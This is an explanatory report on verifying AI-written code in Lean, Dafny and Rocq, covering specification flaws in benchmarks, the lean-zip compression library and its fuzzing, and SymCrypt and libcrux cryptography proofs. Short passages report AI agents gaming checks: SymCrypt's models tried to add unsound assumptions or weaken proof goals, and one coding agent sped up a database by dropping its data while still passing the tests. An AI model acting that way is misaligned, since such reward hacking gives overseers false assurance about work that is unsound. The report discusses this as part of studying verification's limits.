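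Of the 80 faulty references, 48 misuse Lean's notation or types. In 15 of them, a condition that should limit when a requirement applies is written as a requirement, or the other way round. Problem 49, for example, asks for 2ⁿ modulo p, but its reference requires the program to guarantee p > 0, so no program can meet it for p = 0. Another 21 references misstate the task. The one for an encryption exercise describes decryption, and the one for a median uses the midpoint between the smallest and largest values when the list has even length.

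Four problems were impossible because of parts of the benchmark that models couldn't change. A correctness proof for problem 123 would have to settle the Collatz conjecture, and one for problem 39 would have to settle whether infinitely many Fibonacci numbers are prime. Problem 160 came with a faulty helper function. Problem 32 asks for a root of a polynomial as a fraction, but x³ + 2 has no such root.

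Problem 32 also shows how hard it can be to match a hidden specification. Its reference accepts an approximate root, although the English description doesn't mention approximation, and the models' specifications required an exact one. In problem 29, where the task is to return the strings in a list that start with a given prefix, the reference allows any order, but Claude's specification required the original order. The audit found 13 problems with this kind of mismatch between reasonable readings. Writing more specifications helped little. In its extra run, Claude Code wrote 290 specifications for 105 problems, and 15 of them, covering 11 problems, matched the reference.

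A successful proof did not reveal the faults either. Claude Code proved a program correct against 34 of the 81 flawed entries (the 80 faulty references and the one with the faulty helper). It succeeded on 13 of the 17 entries whose fault weakened the specification, and on 21 of the other 64. A proof attempt is therefore least likely to expose faults that weaken the specification, which matter most for safety.

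CLEVER's annotators spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and 15 minutes reviewing each one written by another annotator. The exercises were small and familiar, and the benchmark's main purpose was to have complete specifications. Software projects often meet none of these conditions.

### Ways to test a specification

The simplest way to test a specification is with sample inputs and outputs. In the Microsoft Research article *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) describes two measures. A specification is sound on a set of tests if it accepts all the correct outputs. Its completeness is the share of altered, wrong outputs that it rejects. For example, a linear search for x = 7 in the array 4, 7, 7, 9 should return 1. The full specification rejects the wrong answers 0, 2, 3 and 4. Without the last postcondition, it rejects only 0 and 3. It accepts 2, a later match, and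 4, which means "not found".

This test can find errors that reviewers miss. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two arrays share. It required the result to contain only elements that occur in both arrays, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it for any input. Changing one "implies" to "if and only if" fixes it. The same evaluation found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that people had overlooked.

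How much the test finds depends on the samples, and checking whether a specification accepts an output can be difficult, for instance because statements that begin "for every" may range over infinitely many values. Nair and colleagues describe a reasonable specification for sorting a list and removing duplicates that scored zero on both correct and wrong outputs because Lean couldn't evaluate its conditions automatically. Of the 469 failures they recorded on such tests on VERINA, 357 involved errors in the evaluation software. An earlier study cited in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* used property-based testing, which tries many generated inputs, and flagged 18 of CLEVER's 161 entries. The later audit found more than four times as many.

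A tester can also check a specification by deliberately breaking the program. If the broken program still verifies, the specification is too weak. The simplest version of this test uses a program that does nothing useful. Thakur and colleagues tried one on a task from FVAPPS, an older Lean benchmark with automatically generated specifications. The task was to find the smallest number of coins needed to win every vote in an election, and a program that always returned 0 met all the stated requirements.

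Subtler alterations need more care. Suppose a tester keeps the weak specification from the beginning of this section but breaks linear search by starting the loop at the end of the array. The loop stops at once, and the search always returns "not found". If the old invariant about earlier elements is still in the file, Dafny rejects the program because the invariant fails on entry, which makes the specification look stronger than it is. The tester has to look for new invariants before concluding anything from a rejection.

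*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test that needs no reference specification. Dafny must prove not only that the code's output meets the specification, as is usual, but also that the specification allows no other output.

Their example is a program that returns the larger of two integers a and b, and its only postcondition is that the result is at least a. Dafny takes an arbitrary number that meets the postcondition and tries to prove that it equals the program's output. For a = 2 and b = 5, the number 3 meets the postcondition but the program returns 5, so the proof fails. Linear search with all three postconditions would pass, because those postconditions allow exactly one answer.

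Zeng and colleagues applied this test to three earlier Dafny benchmarks. In DafnySynthesis, 76% of the examples passed, compared with 61% in CloverBench and 43% in DafnyBench, though DafnyBench was never meant to have complete specifications. Some of the failures are false alarms. One repair in the paper adds a postcondition that swapping two elements leaves the array's length unchanged, which Dafny already guarantees for every array. The test also rejects specifications that deliberately leave a choice open. "Return any larger integer" allows many outputs, so no ordinary program could match it exactly.

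Passing verification also doesn't guarantee that a program solves the requested problem, because the code and the specification can share a mistake. One task in VeriEquivBench was to count the ways of arranging n players in a tournament bracket. The model's program computed 2ⁿ⁻¹, its specification required 2ⁿ⁻¹, and Dafny proved that they matched. But 2ⁿ⁻¹ is the number of possible sets of match results in a fixed bracket, not the number of ways to arrange the players. The program had also passed 85% of the model-written tests for the task.

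CLEVER's comparison of two specifications has a similar weakness. In three cases, an agent's specification repeated the error in the reference, so the two were provably equivalent. In two others, no program could meet either specification, and CLEVER's definition counts any two such specifications as equivalent because every program fails both. Failure to find a proof of equivalence may also be only weak evidence that the specifications differ. Nair and colleagues' automatic search found no equivalence proofs for CLEVER, even for the addition problem.

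There is strong evidence that current models can review specifications well, at least when they write their own version and try to prove it equivalent to the reference. The audit listed 81 flaws without using findings from GPT-5.4 or Kimi K2.5, and together these two models found 77 of them. They also wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 sound entries, 5 of which could reasonably be read in two ways. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, since a model that had memorized the references would have tended to repeat their errors. The method is also cheap, with Claude's median cost at about $1.17 per proof attempt and $0.25 for writing a specification or program.

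The remaining option is to ask the user. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs that make their outputs differ. For "find the shared elements from two lists", the user might have to say whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about model-written code rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but such a large rise suggests that a few well-chosen questions are worth asking.

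### Why none of these tests can prove the intention

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, state the difficulty formally. Let U be the set of programs that a user would accept. A specification defines a second set, the programs that satisfy it. A verifier can often decide whether a program belongs to the second set, but it cannot decide whether the program belongs to U, because U exists only in the user's mind and cannot be derived from the English request, which has no formal meaning.

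The tests in the previous section therefore compare the specification with sample outputs, a program, another specification or a model's interpretation. Any of these can be wrong in the same way as the specification. Even the user's answers settle only the cases someone thought to ask about.

Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The request doesn't determine whether the result should be 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed. Both behaviors are easy to specify precisely, and a proof could show that a program implements either one.

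Agreement among models doesn't settle such questions. Councilman and colleagues asked six models for code in Ansible, a language for managing remote computers, to copy a file from one path to another. They meant a copy within the remote machine, but all six models wrote code that copied the file from the user's machine to the remote one. A seventh model acting as judge might well have agreed with them.

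The proposed solution, a system called Astrogator, uses a specification language close enough to English for users to check themselves. A typical line is `install zsh; set default shell for user="dev" to zsh`. Astrogator fills in technical details such as package names from a database, so the database must be trusted too. On 21 tasks, it verified 83% of the correct programs and caught 92% of the incorrect ones. Those figures measure the verifier's performance, not how often a user would notice a wrong line in the specification.

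### Is a specification easier to review than code?

A common reply is that none of this needs to be perfect. People already have to review programs, and a specification is often shorter and simpler than the program it describes. Two lines can specify sorting, however complicated the algorithm, and they don't change when someone rewrites the program to make it faster. In some fields, a published standard already defines what the program must do.

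The argument is weaker for small programs. The solution to CLEVER's problem 53 is `x + y`, which is easier to read than its reference specification. A short specification doesn't guarantee a successful review either. The "strong" specification for shared elements had only two lines. Zeng and colleagues examined 50 expert-written examples from DafnySynthesis, of which 14 were flagged as having problems. An earlier review had flagged 5 and the equivalence test flagged the other 9, although the false alarm about array lengths suggests that the true number of faulty examples is lower.

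However, CLEVER is a somewhat unfair test of the reply. By design, its specifications avoid the most direct way of stating each task, which makes them harder to read. Many of the faults were also simple slips, such as missing parentheses, that automatic checks could catch. A team that wrote specifications for people to review would probably have an error rate below one in two.

*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a larger example from Succinct, a company that builds cryptographic proof systems. Dalal used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to formalize the main theorems of a new protocol in Lean. The original paper contained about 30 pages of unreviewed arguments. The human work took one to two times as long as writing that paper, compared with the ten times that Dalal says is common. Most of that work went into the definitions and theorem statements, which needed dozens of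 rounds of review. A full protocol can require someone to check a thousand lines of Lean.

Some errors were easy to miss. Claude repeatedly swapped "for every" and "there exists", which can change a security claim. For example, "for every attacker there is a simulator that works" allows a different simulator for each attacker, while "there is a simulator that works for every attacker" requires the same one for all of them. Claude also defined attackers who knew less than real ones would, which made the protocol look safer than it was.

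Even so, Dalal found this review much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand, and the formalization exposed an error in one of the paper's privacy claims. The team found most of the problems only after building a tool that showed the English and Lean statements side by side. Dalal recommends that next time people write the definitions and theorem statements themselves and leave only the proofs to the model.

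## lean-zip: a proved compression library that was then attacked

Unlike the short exercises in CLEVER, lean-zip is a whole library, which compresses and decompresses data in the formats of zlib, a widely used C library. In early 2026, AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. That April, the researcher Kiran Gopinathan had another AI agent attack the library over a weekend. The agent found two faults, both outside the code that the proofs covered.

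### How the agents built it

Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, ran the experiment with Claude, which had no special training in theorem proving. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, the work started with a readable implementation, which passed zlib's existing test suite. Claude then stated theorems about the code and proved them. When the essay appeared in February, work was still under way on a faster version and a proof that it was equivalent to the readable one.

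*DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification* (Deutsch, 1996) defines DEFLATE, the format at the core of zlib, as a combination of two methods. The first, LZ77, replaces repeated data with a reference to an earlier copy. For example, abcabcabc becomes abc and an instruction to go back three places and copy six letters. The second, Huffman coding, gives common symbols short codes and rare ones longer codes. No code is the beginning of another, so a decoder can find where each one ends. With the codes 0, 10 and 11, the bits 01011 can only be split into 0, 10 and 11. The zlib and gzip formats both wrap DEFLATE data in a header and a checksum, a number that helps detect damage.

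A proof of the round trip must show that decompression undoes each of these steps. Reading the codes must give back the original symbols, and following the references must rebuild the original bytes.

### Reading the theorem

The main theorem in the essay is short. With simpler names, it looks like this:

```
theorem zlib_roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (hsize : data.size < 1024 ^ 3) :
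    decompressSingle (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Here `data` is any array of bytes, and `level` is the compression level, which trades speed for size. The usual levels run from 0 to 9, but the theorem covers every `UInt8` value, from 0 to 255. The precondition `hsize` limits the data to less than one gibibyte (1024³ bytes). The last line guarantees that the decompressor returns `.ok data`, which means that it succeeds without an error and returns exactly the original bytes.

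The one-gibibyte bound comes from the proof, not from the zlib format. To reason about a recursive function in Lean, one must show that it stops. One way is to add a counter, called fuel, that goes down at every step and stops the function when it reaches zero. The proof must then show that the fuel lasts until the function finishes its work. The AI chose a bound that was sufficient for this proof, but according to the essay, a human engineer would probably have eliminated it.

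Slides published by Lean (2026) in June show a version without the fixed bound. The caller instead passes a maximum output size, and the theorem holds for any data up to that size. Such a limit is useful because a small malicious file can expand until it fills a computer's memory. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that decompression stops at the limit, since it only applies to data within it. The project's README, *lean-zip* by kim-em (Morrison's account name), also warns that the streaming functions have no built-in limit.

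The same README, from March, describes the package as "Lean 4 bindings for zlib and Zstandard compression", meaning it lets Lean programs call the existing C libraries. Its first example uses `Zlib.compress`, but the theorem is about `ZlibEncode.compress`, from the version written in Lean. A programmer who wants the guarantee has to call `ZlibEncode.compress`.

### A compressor that does nothing

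The following program satisfies the same kind of theorem, with no limit on size:

```
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data
def decompressSingle (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data

theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) :
    decompressSingle (compress data level) = .ok data := rfl
```

The round-trip property, that decompressing compressed data returns the original, is weak as a full description of a compression library. A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged satisfy it. The proof in Lean is the single word `rfl`, because the two sides of the equation are identical once Lean expands the definitions.

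Requiring the output to be shorter than the input would not fix the specification, because no program can shorten every input and still recover it exactly. There are 256ⁿ different arrays of n bytes but only (256ⁿ − 1)/255 shorter ones, so at least two inputs would share an output, and the decompressor could return only one of them. A program can guarantee that data never grows by more than a few bytes, but one that returns its input unchanged also meets that requirement.

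The theorem also covers only files produced by lean-zip's own compressor. A decompressor could reject every file made by another program, or crash on damaged files, and still satisfy it. The theorem sets no limits on speed or memory use.

The essay also reports round-trip proofs, with the same weakness, for raw DEFLATE and gzip, and Gopinathan lists Huffman coding and the CRC32 checksum among the parts with proofs. Neither account mentions a theorem that lean-zip conforms to the DEFLATE standard. Their evidence for conformance is the test suite. The tests would catch a decompressor that returned its input, since it would fail on the first properly compressed file. But they cover a finite number of files, so both the tests and the proof could miss a rare misreading of the standard.

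A conformity theorem needs a formal description of the format. Senjak and Hofmann (2016) wrote one in *An implementation of Deflate in Coq*, for the proof assistant now called Rocq, because they found the published standard unclear in places. With such a description, the theorem can require the compressor to produce only valid DEFLATE files and the decompressor to return the right data for every valid file, including those made by other programs. This would exclude the compressor that does nothing. The theorem still wouldn't cover speed or memory use, and someone would have to check the formal description against the English standard.

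It is also possible to prove selected facts about a format. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a blog post inspired by lean-zip, describes a Lean decompressor for Zstandard, a newer format. Zstandard uses a table of states, each of which stands for a symbol and determines how many bits to read to find the next state. The theorem guarantees four things about any table that the program builds:

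- it has the right number of states;
- each symbol has as many states as its frequency requires;
- every step leads to a state that exists;
- for each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states can lead there.

Several models could prove this in about 20 minutes, for a small fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The theorem applies only when the program builds a table, so a program that always failed would satisfy it. The blogger's unit tests, which used the three sample tables in the Zstandard standard, would catch such a program.

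### 105 million attempts to break it

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (Gopinathan, 2026) describes a test of lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Gopinathan first removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the C version of zlib, then gave the remaining code to a Claude agent. Gopinathan didn't tell the agent that any of the code was verified, out of concern that it might give up early if it knew.

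The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours. They targeted compression, the decompression of raw DEFLATE and gzip data, and the extraction of ZIP, tar and compressed tar archives. The agent also used tools that detect memory errors while a program runs, and wrote 48 files modelled on known vulnerabilities in zlib. In 105,823,818 executions, it found four inputs that caused crashes. None exposed a memory error in the Lean application code.

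That is a good result for software that reads untrusted files, but the round-trip theorem probably contributed little to it, because Lean's own rules prevent most memory errors. A library in another memory-safe language might have done about as well. The tools that Gopinathan names look for crashes and memory errors, so they would not detect a decompressor that silently returned the wrong bytes. The proof rules out that error, but only for data that lean-zip itself compressed.

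Memory safety can also be proved for existing C code, without rewriting the library. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes such proofs for another compression library. Agents completed 22 theorems about parts of its decoder, while people kept control of the specifications. The theorems hold only if callers meet the preconditions. The work also revealed that the C code had undefined behaviour when the decoder received no input, meaning that the rules of C place no restriction on what the program does in that case.

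### Two faults and the premises they broke

The first fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. An archive's header gives the size of the data it contains, and the program requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A tiny file with an enormous figure in its header could therefore make the program run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use this to stop the program (a denial of service) but not to take it over. The standard `unzip` tool checks the figure before requesting memory.

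This fault broke the premise that the specification matches what people want, because the archive reader had no specification and no theorems. Gopinathan's description of the code left after the removals as "purely the verified code" was therefore too generous. Even a round-trip theorem for archives would have missed the fault, because it would cover only archives that lean-zip had made correctly. Catching it would take a theorem about every possible file, such as one stating that the program never requests more memory than a set limit.

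The second fault, which was more serious, was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for tasks such as reserving memory. When a program requested an array close to the largest size the computer could represent, the calculation of the required space overflowed and produced a small number. The runtime then reserved too little memory, and reading a file could write past the end of that memory. Attackers can sometimes use such a buffer overflow to take control of a program. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

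The fault broke the premise that the code that runs is the code the proof is about. In the proof, an array of bytes is a mathematical object that cannot run out of memory, while in the compiled program it is a block of memory managed by C++ code. The theorem is still true. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, points out that trusting the kernel is enough to believe the theorem. But anyone who runs lean-zip also has to trust the compiler and the runtime.

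Lean's developers fixed the runtime within days. According to the release notes for version 4.29.1, published on 14 April (Lean, 2026), the runtime now checks the arithmetic wherever it reserves memory, so an impossible request causes an out-of-memory error instead of an overflow. The developers issued the same fix that day for the older 4.28 versions. This removes the danger of an attacker writing into memory, but a malicious archive could still crash lean-zip unless the archive reader checks the stated size against the file, as `unzip` does. Gopinathan's post mentions no such fix.

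The README describes another weakness, this one involving the premise about the environment. When lean-zip extracts an archive, it creates a folder and then writes files into it. Between the two steps, another user of the same computer could replace the folder with a link to somewhere else. A fix would need operating-system functions that Lean's standard library doesn't provide, according to the README. A proof about the extraction code would miss the problem if it assumed that nothing else changes the folder between the two steps.

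Gopinathan's title is somewhat misleading because the Lean proofs didn't cover the parts that failed. But Lean's developers had given him reason to challenge them. In their June slides, they still summarize the project by saying that the AI "proved the code correct", and a user would reasonably assume that this covers opening a ZIP file.

### Earlier verified systems

The same pattern had appeared earlier in CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the behaviour of programs. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. As Gopinathan notes, they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization stages but some in its front end, which processes the source code first and was unverified at the time.

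In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which keep data consistent across several computers even when messages arrive late or a machine fails. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code, none of them in the verified protocols. Most were at the boundary with unverified code, such as code that sends messages over the network or saves data to disk. For example, a proof might hold only if no message arrives twice, but a real network can deliver duplicates. Other bugs were in the specifications and the verification tools.

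In all three cases, the verified parts held up well, and the limits of the proofs would have been a good guide to where to look for bugs. lean-zip is the weakest evidence of the three, because its attackers looked mainly for memory errors, which Lean prevents anyway. Csmith, by contrast, tested whether compiled programs gave the right answers, which is what CompCert's proof covers.

### Making the library faster without losing the proof

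The readable version of lean-zip was a starting point. The February essay proposes using a simple program as the specification for a faster one. If a fast decompressor gives the same result as the simple one for every possible input, it inherits the simple one's theorems:

```
decompressFast (compress data) = decompress (compress data) = .ok data
```

The first step uses the equivalence of the two decompressors, and the second uses the original theorem. Equivalence also covers damaged files and files from other programs, because the two versions must agree on those too. For the compressor, equivalence is often too strict. A better compressor may find a longer repetition and produce a different, shorter file, and decompression only needs to restore the original data. In that case, the round-trip property has to be proved again.

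By November, agents had made a long series of such changes. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Lean checked the proof after each one, so a change that broke the guarantee could not be accepted until the proof worked again. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, while a library written in Rust took 5.77 seconds. Other highly optimized libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory. De Moura sees such proofs as guardrails that let AI attempt optimizations engineers might otherwise avoid.

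The theorem protects only the properties it states, though. If agents had to preserve only the round trip and were rewarded only for speed, the highest-scoring compressor would return its input unchanged. Lorica mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the change passed the tests. A project like lean-zip therefore also has to measure the size of its output and keep testing against other zlib software.

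A task with only one correct output avoids this problem. In *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, Gopinathan (2026) had agents write a very fast program for FizzBuzz, a counting game in which "Fizz" replaces multiples of 3, "Buzz" replaces multiples of 5, and "FizzBuzz" replaces multiples of both. The program is 1,053 lines of assembly language, and one Lean theorem covers every byte it prints on up to 64 threads. Even its slowest run, at 334 GB per second, beat the fastest recorded human-written version on the same machine. In July, the ImperialViolet blogger had used a different tool and several models to try to prove assembly code equivalent to Lean functions, and had succeeded only with tiny functions.

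## SymCrypt: cryptographic code checked against a published standard

lean-zip came with no theorem that it follows the DEFLATE standard. In cryptography, researchers now prove this kind of conformity for code in everyday use. Standards bodies publish the algorithms as detailed pseudocode, and official test vectors give sample inputs with their correct outputs. Whoever writes the formal specification can copy from an independent, public description, so the specification gap is narrower than in the earlier cases.

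SymCrypt is Microsoft's cryptographic library for Windows and Azure Linux. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) report proofs for 16,680 lines of Rust code, some of it part of SymCrypt and some experimental. The most relevant algorithms here are SHA-3, a hash function that turns any data into a short fingerprint, and ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key and should withstand attacks by quantum computers. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, the verified versions of both already run in preview builds of Windows.

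### Copying the standard into Lean

The team wrote the specifications partly by hand and partly with AI agents, and people reviewed them against the standards. Each Lean specification follows its standard line by line to make the review easier. Where the standard has a loop, the specification has the same loop, even if a shorter formula would have simplified the proofs. The table gives sizes in lines.

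| | Text of the standard | Lean specification | Rust code | Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 | 1,847 | 140 | 1,741 | 10,823 |
| ML-KEM | 3,628 | 308 | 2,349 | 25,389 |
| All verified components | 25,729 | 2,827 | 16,680 | 124,777 |

These specifications can also run, though slowly, so the team tried them on the official test vectors. They then proved facts about the specifications themselves. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials with the number-theoretic transform (NTT), a relative of the Fourier transform, which the standard describes both mathematically in words and in pseudocode. The team proved that the pseudocode matches the mathematical description, which could have exposed an error in copying the standard or a mistake in the standard itself.

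### Translating Rust into Lean

ML-KEM works with remainders after division by 3329. Division is slow, so the Rust code multiplies and shifts instead. This is a slightly simplified example from Ho and colleagues:

```
fn reduce(x: &mut u64) {
    let q = (*x * 1290168) >> 32;
    *x = *x - q * 3329;
}
```

The constant 1,290,168 is 2³² / 3329, rounded up. Multiplying by it and dropping the last 32 bits therefore comes close to dividing by 3329. For x = 5000, q is 1 and the function changes x to 1671, the correct remainder.

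A tool called Charon extracts an intermediate form of the program from the Rust compiler, and Aeneas translates that into Lean. Rust restricts which parts of a program can change a piece of data while others are using it. Aeneas relies on this to leave memory addresses out of the translation, so a function that changes x in place becomes one that returns a new value:

```
def reduce (x : U64) : Result U64 := do
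  let a ← x * 1290168
  let q ← a >>> 32
  let b ← q * 3329
  x - b
```

Each arrow marks a step that can fail, for instance because a product doesn't fit in 64 bits. In Rust, such a failure is a panic, which normally stops the program. The theorem covers both panics and wrong answers:

```
theorem reduce_spec (x : U64) (h : x.val < 2 * 3329) :
  reduce x {| r => r.val = x.val % 3329 |}
```

If x is below 6658, the function finishes without a panic and returns the remainder. A tactic steps through the translated code and leaves three arithmetic goals, which another tactic proves: the second product fits, the subtraction doesn't go below zero, and the result is the remainder.

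The theorems about whole algorithms have the same form. The theorem for ML-KEM decapsulation, which recovers the shared key from a received message, assumes that the key object is valid. It guarantees that the function either returns exactly what the standard prescribes or reports one of two errors: a buffer of the wrong length or a lack of memory.

### What the agents did, and what people did

Agents wrote about 5,100 theorems, including many of the intermediate lemmas and loop invariants. Ho and colleagues estimate the cost at a few dollars per line of Rust. Early in the project, verifying the NTT part of ML-KEM alone took about six months. By September, an agent needed about a week to formalize, write and verify another algorithm, and human review took a few more days.

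The models still tried to cheat by adding unsound assumptions or weakening the goals, so agents could not edit specifications, axioms or the Rust code during the proof stage without human approval. People also reviewed the main theorem statements before the proofs began.

One agent proof shows that a loop in ML-KEM always ends. The loop takes three bytes at a time from a pseudorandom stream, reads them as two 12-bit numbers, and keeps those below 3329 until it has 256. Without the proof, it might seem that the loop could reject numbers forever. The proof uses the fact that the stream eventually repeats, and that each repetition contains 43 groups of three zero bytes in the right position. Each group supplies two acceptable zeros, so three repetitions are enough. An agent wrote the 1,400 lines of proof in under an hour. The stream takes so long to repeat, however, that the proof gives no useful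 limit on the loop's running time.

Klaus and colleagues at the company Runtime Verification gave AI provers a smaller role in the work described in their May 2026 experience report. They worked on eight targets in Plonky3 and RISC Zero, libraries for proving to someone else that a computation ran correctly. They stated six theorems about one function as translated by a tool called Hax. Aleph proved two of them, and the other four still ended in `sorry`. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* lists six finished theorems for a version translated with Aeneas.

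Aleph handled case distinctions and simple arithmetic well. People had to find the loop invariants, choose the library lemmas for harder algebra and decide which axioms to accept about outside code. They also needed to read the theorem statements closely. One of the two theorems Aleph proved bounds the function's result by the distance to a final target, but only for calls in which no further input is due.

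The agents used on SymCrypt a few months later did write loop invariants. Better models probably explain part of the difference, but Ho and colleagues also built 29,000 lines of Lean code to support this kind of proof. They verified the Rust code largely as its engineers had written it, whereas Klaus and colleagues sometimes had to rewrite a function in simpler Rust before Aeneas could translate it. In those cases, the proof covers the rewritten function, and only their judgement supports the claim that it matches the original.

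### The translator and the compiler

A mistake in Charon or Aeneas could mean that a correct proof is about a different program, so both belong to the trusted base. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes three classes of mismatch between Rust programs and Hax's translations of them into F*, another proof language. Ho and colleagues run the same tests in Rust and in Lean to check their models of Rust's standard library, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

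The Rust compiler also has to turn the intermediate form into correct machine code. Some proofs use tactics that, like the one Irving used to derive a contradiction, accept the results of compiled Lean code. Other proofs rely on axioms about code that Aeneas can't translate, including a function that wipes secrets from memory. The team also modelled 133 special processor operations, writing Rust versions of 122 based mainly on the manufacturers' manuals and using axioms for the other 11.

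Apple verified corecrypto, its library on more than 2.5 billion active devices, differently. Its engineers translated the C code for ML-KEM and the signature algorithm ML-DSA by hand into the language Cryptol, and a tool checked that the translation matched the C code. Another program translated the Cryptol version into the proof assistant Isabelle, where the engineers had written the standards by hand. They used more than 50,000 proof steps to show that the two matched. They also proved that faster assembly routines were equivalent to the C routines they replace. A check would fail if the engineers had mistranslated the code, but only review can catch a mistake in their translation of the standards. Apple also relies on the C compiler being correct, and on testing for some message sizes in ML-DSA.

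### Bugs that the proofs exposed

Apple found a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that could, in rare cases, produce wrong output. Apple says its existing tests could have missed the error.

Ho and colleagues found a bug in SHAKE, a variant of SHA-3 that can deliver its output over several calls. If one call stopped partway through an eight-byte block, the next call could overwrite bytes it had just produced. A single call always gave the right output, but ML-KEM makes several. The proof failed in exactly this case, and the agent drafted a bug report with a one-line fix. Microsoft's engineers also found the bug by testing, and outside auditors independently found a faulty assertion in ML-KEM that the project had also discovered.

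A more dangerous bug was in code for FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM. A function compares two arrays and should return 255 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. It collects all the differing bits in a 16-bit number, `diff`, and then computes:

```
((diff as u32).wrapping_sub(1) >> 8) as u8
```

If the arrays are equal, `diff` is 0, and subtracting 1 wraps around to a number whose 32 bits are all 1. The function returns eight of those bits, or 255. For unequal arrays, `diff` − 1 fits in 16 bits, so a shift by 16 would leave 0. The code shifted by only 8, so it also returned 255 when `diff` was 65,535 and reported very different arrays as equal. FrodoKEM uses this comparison to reject manipulated messages, and the bug let the output depend on a secret even when the check should have failed.

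### Correct code can still leak a key

The comparison has this awkward form because an ordinary one would stop at the first difference, so its running time could reveal secrets, as with linear search. A leak through running time or another physical effect is called a side channel. Code whose running time doesn't depend on secrets is called constant-time.

SymCrypt's Lean proofs don't cover leakage. Its engineers write the Rust code in a constant-time style and look for leaks in the compiled program with other tools. Checking the compiled program matters because a compiler can turn constant-time source code into code that branches on a secret, as Bhargavan (2026) explains in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*.

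Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library released in November, does not rely on a compiler. Language models wrote all its algorithms in assembly, with Lean proofs that each matches its specification and runs in constant time. The proofs depend on descriptions of six processor families, which models also wrote and people reviewed. An error in those descriptions could hide a leak or a wrong result. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) also worked at the machine-code level to prove security properties of Signal's messaging library.

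Code can also implement a weak standard correctly. Schwabe (2025), in *Towards a new generation of cryptographic software*, lists wrong proofs and hidden assumptions among the problems found while the US standards institute NIST was choosing its post-quantum algorithms. A separate proof about the standard can address this. Almeida, Arranz Olmos and colleagues (2024), in *Formally verifying Kyber Episode V*, presented a machine-checked security proof for ML-KEM itself. The proof covers attackers who can have other messages decrypted while they try to break one.

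libshrincs, released in August 2026, joins both kinds of proof. It is a small C library for a one-time signature scheme that forms part of a proposal for Bitcoin. One proof in Rocq shows that the C code matches a specification. Another shows that forging a signature under the same specification is no easier than breaking at least one of six assumptions about hash functions. Language models wrote most of both proofs, about 22,000 lines in all. A reviewer of the security proof needs to read only a few hundred lines of definitions and theorem statements.

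Late in the project, while writing a guide for such reviewers, the developers noticed that four of the six assumptions were false. A two-line attack broke each of them every time. Rocq had correctly accepted the theorem's proof, but one false assumption is enough to make the security guarantee empty, so the theorem had given no evidence about how hard forgery is. The developers repaired the assumptions but don't rule out further mistakes. The theorem still gives no numerical estimate of security against quantum attackers. It also covers only attackers who choose a message before seeing the public key, which suits the planned use but is weaker than the usual requirement.

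### The dispute over libcrux

libcrux, a Rust library from the company Cryspen, contains verified and unverified parts. In February 2026, the security firm Symbolic Software published several vulnerabilities in it and related libraries. Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied that the bugs were in unverified code and that nobody had yet found one in the verified code. The reply also described nine years of experience with HACL*, an older verified library. Its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but bugs in the small unverified parts were more common.

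The same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) described three mistakes in libcrux's specifications and proofs for ML-KEM. One concerned a step that expands a d-bit number y. The standard's formula amounts to (3329y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down. Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead of 2^(d−1), so for d = 1 it expanded 0 to 832 instead of 0. The two formulas disagree on every input for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10, but for d = 11 they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, so the post overstates this slightly when it reports a disagreement on every input.

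The Rust code had the correct formula, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed. But the build settings made the checker accept that part without checking it. The settings also made it accept, unchecked, a false lemma stating that 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit. The documentation listed the file containing that lemma as fully verified.

Bhargavan's claim still holds in a narrow sense, because none of these three mistakes made the library compute a wrong answer. But users had less assurance than the documentation suggested. Running the specification on the official test vectors, as Microsoft does, would very probably have exposed the wrong constant.

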